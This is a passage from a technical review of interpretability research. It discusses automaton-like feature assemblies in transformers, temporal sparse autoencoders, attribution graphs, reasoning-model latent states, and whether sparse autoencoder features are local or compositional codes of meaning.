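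Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, tested whether one can recover transition rates from a transformer's activations. X trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a process with four hidden states and six visible symbols. In the easy condition, the symbols revealed the hidden state fairly well, and in the hard condition they revealed very little. X then sorted the activations into four clusters, treated each cluster as a state, and compared the transition rates with the true ones. The error measure is Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match:

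| Source of the states | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained transformer | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Sparse autoencoder on the trained transformer | 0.117 | 0.258 | 0.416 |
| Untrained transformer | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Trained transformer, shuffled state labels | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |

The sparse autoencoder did not improve recovery in any condition. This is only modest evidence against sparse autoencoders in general, because X tried a single small one with fixed settings. The result for the untrained transformer matters more for the Anthropic assemblies. In the easy condition, the untrained transformer did almost as well as the trained one, because the symbols revealed most of the structure. HTML is probably an easy case too, because `<` and `>` mark the steps clearly. Regular transitions between the HTML features would therefore not be enough to show that the model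 had learned a state machine without a comparison to the transitions in an untrained or scrambled model.

X also intervened on the states by replacing the activation at one position with the average for a chosen state. In the easy condition, the chosen state's average reduced the divergence from that state's true output from 0.785 to 0.323, while a wrong state's average raised it to 0.938. In the hard condition, the right and wrong states' averages gave almost the same divergence, 0.0223 and 0.0228. X does not claim that models of natural language contain state machines.

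### Autoencoders that model time

A standard sparse autoencoder processes each token's activations separately, which makes it an odd tool for finding systems that unfold over many tokens. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) shows that its training objective amounts to assuming that features at different positions are independent. But in the language models studied, the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in an activation. The paper proposes an alternative that splits each activation into a part predictable from the earlier text and a part that is new.

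Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, instead give each feature a memory:

hₜ = λhₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)aₜ

Here aₜ is the feature's new activation at token t, hₜ is the value used to reconstruct the model's activations, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the autoencoder learns separately for each feature. A feature with a λ near 0 follows the current token, and one with a λ near 1 changes slowly. Most features were fast, and the few slow ones carried information about the wider context. In a system like the one for HTML, fast features could mark the steps of the cycle, while a slow one could indicate that the text is a web page rather than a chat log.

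## What the finding shows about circuits and composition

Bricken and colleagues note that their automaton-like assemblies "aren't circuits in the conventional sense". A circuit is a group of features or neurons that the model's weights connect within a single forward pass. The features in an assembly are not connected this way and affect one another only through the tokens the model generates.

### Links through weights and links through tokens

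When one feature connects to another through weights, doubling its activation doubles its contribution to the other feature. A connection through generated text passes on only which token was chosen. Once `div` is in the text, the one-layer model's next forward pass is the same whether `div` had a probability of 30% or 90%, and it would be the same if a person had typed the tag name.

Anthropic's later work on circuits studies how features are linked through a model's weights. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder is related to the sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce what the MLP blocks compute, and each of its features can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one. They trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million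 for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

From the transcoder they build an attribution graph, which shows how the model arrived at one next token on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the likely outputs and the errors that the transcoder makes. The link from feature s to feature t has the strength

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the total weight of all the direct paths between the two features. Adding up the links into a feature gives its input before the activation function. For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" link to features that promote each word's first letter, and these link to features that promote "DAG".

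The method has large gaps even for a single token. The 18-layer model with the transcoder in place gave the same most likely token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues correct for this on each prompt by adding the transcoder's errors back in, but the corrected version may still reach the right output by a different mechanism from the original model's. They also take the attention patterns as given, so the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why. They prune the graph to make it readable, which typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour.

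A graph of this kind stops at the logits for one token, so the HTML cycle would need a separate graph for each step. The `>` at the end of one graph would reappear in the next as part of the prompt, with no links leading into it. A researcher could join the graphs at the written tokens, but the result would describe only one text, whereas an automaton gives the probabilities of all the texts the system might produce.

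### Deeper models

Every feature in the one-layer model both detects a pattern in the text and changes the model's next-token predictions. A model with dozens of layers can use different features for detection and prediction, in which case it might not contain the simple automata found in A/0.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured this division from the weights alone. They compared each feature's encoder weights with the input token vectors to see which tokens activate it, and its decoder direction with the output token vectors to see which tokens it promotes. A feature passed their test if its top ten tokens were similar in spelling and in the model's representation, and if its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. They set the thresholds at the medians of a reference layer, so the pass rates are more useful for comparing layers than as absolute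 figures.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of features that passed the test for output tokens rose from almost zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. The share that passed for input tokens was very high at the start and negligible after the first third of the model. Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B had an average pass rate of about a quarter, which was higher in the early and late layers than in the middle. This split between input and output tokens cannot appear in the Gemma models because they use one matrix for reading and writing tokens.

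Liu and Deng also removed features during real forward passes in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. In 88–100% of pairs, removing a feature that had passed the output test changed the logit of its top token more than removing a comparable feature that had failed. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for features that passed and 0.02 to 0.13 for those that failed. A feature that fails the test can still be useful, since it may respond to a broad context or do another job. Some features mainly affect where the next layer's attention goes.

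These results suggest that in Llama the feature that responds to `<` and the one that promotes `div` are usually many layers apart. A written token would activate an early feature, a circuit would carry the signal through the middle layers, and a late feature would promote the next token. The automaton would then be built from circuits, and its states would be harder to identify with single features.

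Deeper models have a second route from one step to the next, because attention in later layers can read the activations at earlier positions, including those of the features that made the last token likely. A feature can therefore influence the next step even if the sampled token is one that the feature did not make more likely. To separate the two routes, a researcher could replace the sampled token, leave the earlier activations in place and see which features become active.

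### Whether training can make features cooperate

In a footnote, Bricken and colleagues add that the model did not learn its features to work together. Pretraining changes the weights in the direction

Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

where x is a text from the dataset and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The model's own choices never enter the text, so training cannot strengthen a feature for writing a token that another feature will use. The HTML features fit together because people's HTML has a regular order.

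Reinforcement learning can change this. In its simplest form, the model writes a whole text, receives a reward R for it, and changes its weights in the direction

R · Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

If a language model is trained on the quality of its whole output, a token that improves the rest of the text becomes more likely, even if people would rarely write it there. One feature could then come to promote a token because of what another feature does after it. Bricken and colleagues suggest that models trained this way might have systems whose features "co-evolved and adapted to work together", but their one-layer model had no such training.

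#### Written states

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, studied a model that writes down each state of an automaton in turn. In their hardest task, the model receives a list of rearrangements of five objects and writes the resulting arrangement after each one. Each of the 60 possible arrangements is a state. The researchers trained a transformer similar to GPT-2 on correct sequences.

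The researchers could match 90.0% of the neurons in the last MLP layer to a particular resulting state. Prompts activated nearly the same neurons when they led to the same state, and almost entirely different neurons when they led to different states. An error in the last written state reduced accuracy on the next state to 0.017, while errors in earlier states made almost no difference, so the written token was carrying the state from one step to the next.

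Further training on sequences with such errors raised accuracy from 0.017 to 0.896. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retrained model recovers the correct state from activations at the previous position, which would be the second route described above. The automaton still failed on longer sequences. After training on sequences of up to 20 steps, the model got 99% of 20-step sequences right, 24% of 24-step sequences and none with 30 steps.

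This is good evidence that tokens can link the steps of a learned automaton. It isn't evidence about co-adaptation, because the researchers chose the notation and supplied the correct states during training. The model learned to use written states from text it had not written, just as the one-layer model learned HTML.

#### Reasoning models

Models that developers have trained to write out long chains of reasoning are a more natural place to look. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, compared four such models with the base models they came from. They took the activations at the end of each written sentence, compressed them to a few dimensions and fitted a process that switches between hidden states. These averages are for the base model and then the reasoning model:

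| Model pair | Probability of staying in a state | Effective number of states | Distance from random switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.70 → 0.82 | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.78 → 0.79 | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.39 → 0.61 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.78 → 0.77 | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.43 → 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 0.74 → 0.79 | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.55 → 0.60 |

Despite the title, persistence rose clearly in only two of the four pairs. Harrasse and colleagues put more weight on the last column, which rose in every pair and measures how far the transition probabilities are from being equal. But this column adds little to the other two. If a state follows itself with probability p, and none of the K − 1 other states follows it with a probability above 1/K, its distance from random switching is exactly p − 1/K. All eight averages in the last column are within 0.02 of the values this formula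 gives. The increase therefore reflects more states or greater persistence, and provides little information about the order in which different states follow each other.

Harrasse and colleagues propose that reinforcement learning makes states persist because it rewards a consistent strategy. Suppose staying in the current state is always worth at least γ more than switching. If the model chooses between K states by a softmax with temperature β, it stays with a probability of at least 1/(1 + (K − 1)e^(−γ/β)). With five states and γ equal to three times β, this lower bound is 0.83. But γ is an assumption that the experiments do not measure.

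Most of the experiments do not involve reinforcement learning on the model's own text. Three of the four reasoning models learned by imitating text from DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model. Imitation was enough to produce the change when Harrasse and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 of DeepSeek-R1's texts, as the effective number of states on a set of mathematics problems rose from 2 to 9 within the first quarter of training. The fourth reasoning model, QwQ-32B, was not trained this way, but comparing it with its base model cannot separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the rest of its training.

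#### Features that depend on particular tokens

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that seemed to represent reasoning. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they chose the 100 features whose activations differed most between reasoning and ordinary text. They then inserted into ordinary text a few of the tokens each feature responded to most strongly, such as "wait". Between 45% and 90% of the features became noticeably more active, though these figures include small effects.

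Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, to examine 248 of the remaining features. It wrote ordinary text meant to activate each feature and reworded reasoning text to make the feature inactive. None of the features met their standard for a genuine reasoning feature, but the standard is strict, and they accept that information about reasoning could be spread over many features.

A feature that responds to "wait" is unlikely to represent reasoning, but an assembly requires features like it. If another feature makes the model write "wait", the token links the two features. Ma and colleagues tested only the step from the token to the feature that responds to it. They did not look for features that make the model write "wait", or check whether the link grew stronger during reinforcement learning.

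None of these three studies tests co-adaptation directly. A direct test could compare a model trained by reinforcement learning on its own text with a separately pretrained model that had only imitated the same text. If links through tokens were stronger in the first model, its features would probably have adapted to one another.

### Why "the" in physics has its own feature

The HTML features combine over time, each contributing one step to a longer text. Composition can also mean building one representation from independent parts, such as the word "the" and the subject of physics. The features in "Towards Monosemanticity" combine in this second way much less than Bricken and colleagues expected.

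The dictionary A/4 has over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. In A/2, one feature responds to "the" in machine learning text and promotes "dataset" and "classifier". Another, for abstract algebra and topology, promotes "quotient" and "subgroup", and a third, for gravitation and field theory, promotes "gauge", "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". It makes sense for a model to separate the German article "die" from the English verb, but "the" means much the same in all these subjects.

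A representation with one feature for each combination of word and subject is a local code. A compositional code would have one feature for "the" and another for physics, and both would be active on "the" in a physics text. A compositional code needs far fewer features, for example 20 instead of 100 for ten words in ten subjects.

The compositional code has a disadvantage in a one-layer model, where features act almost directly on the logits and their effects simply add up. The table gives an invented example. It shows the logit of "Lagrangian" minus the logit of a neutral word, "result":

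| Current word and subject | Difference that fits the data | Sum of separate effects |
|---|---|---|
| Another word, ordinary text | −8 | −8 |
| "the", ordinary text | −7 | −7 |
| Another word, physics | −4 | −4 |
| "the", physics | −1 | −3 |

Here "the" adds 1 to the difference and physics adds 4, which gives −3 for "the" in physics. The model would produce "Lagrangian" once for every 20 times it produced "result", when the right rate is about once for every 2.7. Adding 2 to the effect of "the" would correct this but also make "Lagrangian" seven times too likely after "the" in ordinary text. A separate feature for "the" in physics can add the missing 2 only in physics text. Bricken and colleagues call the resulting predictions "sharper".

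One explanation in "Towards Monosemanticity" for the local code is that the transformer has separate representations of "the" and physics, and the sparse autoencoder merges them. The L1 penalty favours merging. Suppose that the two representations are at right angles and each has an activation of 1. Two features would incur a penalty of 2λ, whereas one feature pointing between them would reconstruct the same activations with a penalty of √2 λ, about 1.41λ. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom also warn that sparse autoencoders are biased towards local codes, while a more flexible compositional code might serve the language model better.

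The other explanation is that the transformer itself has a local code, because it needs the sharper predictions. Bricken and colleagues think this is true to some extent. Both explanations could be partly right, and the logit weights could help distinguish them. If the autoencoder had merged independent parts, changing the subject from mathematics to physics should alter the logit weights of the "the" features by the same amount as those of the "of" features, after allowing for the features' different scales. Any consistent difference would be evidence for a local code in the transformer.

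The argument from sharper predictions is weaker for deeper models, except in their last layers. An early layer could represent "the" and physics separately, and a later MLP block could combine them before the model makes its prediction.

Which explanation is right also affects how to interpret the automata. A/0/20 is active on `<` in HTML, so it is also a token-in-context feature, which is why a single feature can serve as a state. In a compositional code, the state would be a combination of a `<` feature and an HTML feature, and the chat-log system could use the same `<` feature. If the autoencoder merges representations that are separate in the transformer, it makes the model look more like a simple automaton than it is.

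### Features and word meanings

On a related question in philosophy, Grindrod (2026) argues in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* that features are not the basic parts of word meanings. Grindrod defends holism, the view that words have their meanings through their relations to other words, as an account of how language models represent meaning. These models place words with similar meanings close together. Features seem to offer an alternative account, in which the meaning of "king" might consist of parts such as "royal", "masculine" and "leader".

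The sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation by adding features together, but Grindrod argues by analogy that this does not make the features parts of a meaning. If we printed each English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten strips, we could rebuild many words from shared strips, but the strips would not be parts of the words' meanings.

Grindrod's main evidence is what the features respond to. On the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, only four features in A/1 make a noticeable contribution. The strongest responds to forms of "grow". The others respond to "-ing" endings, to words that come before "me" or "myself", and to verbs about the body. These features separate the verb from its ending, but they don't break the meaning of "grow" into anything simpler. The features in larger dictionaries seem to be even less basic. A small dictionary might have features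 for two shapes and three colours, while a larger one might have six features for the combinations, such as "blue square".

This is a reasonable case against treating features as units of meaning, although "growing" is a single example that Grindrod chose for its clarity. The example also comes from a layer that acts directly on next-token predictions, where we would expect features to reflect what comes next as much as what a word means. In the blue square example, as with "the" in physics, the autoencoder may have merged parts that the model represents separately.

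Grindrod concludes that holism can include features by treating them as further points in the network of related meanings, as long as the features are countable. Directions in a continuous space are not countable, because there is always another direction between any two. Grindrod answers that most of these directions would be meaningless. For example, we should not expect a meaningful feature halfway between one for salt and one for air conditioning.

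That answer relies on intuition and may not hold for every kind of feature. Bricken and colleagues raise the possibility of "feature manifolds", continuous families of directions that no finite list of features would describe uniquely. Clarke and colleagues mention the days of the week, whose features lie around a circle. There are only seven days, but a similar arrangement for heights or dates might have meaningful points all along it. Grindrod accepts that some aspects of meaning, such as how tall someone must be to count as "tall", are probably continuous.
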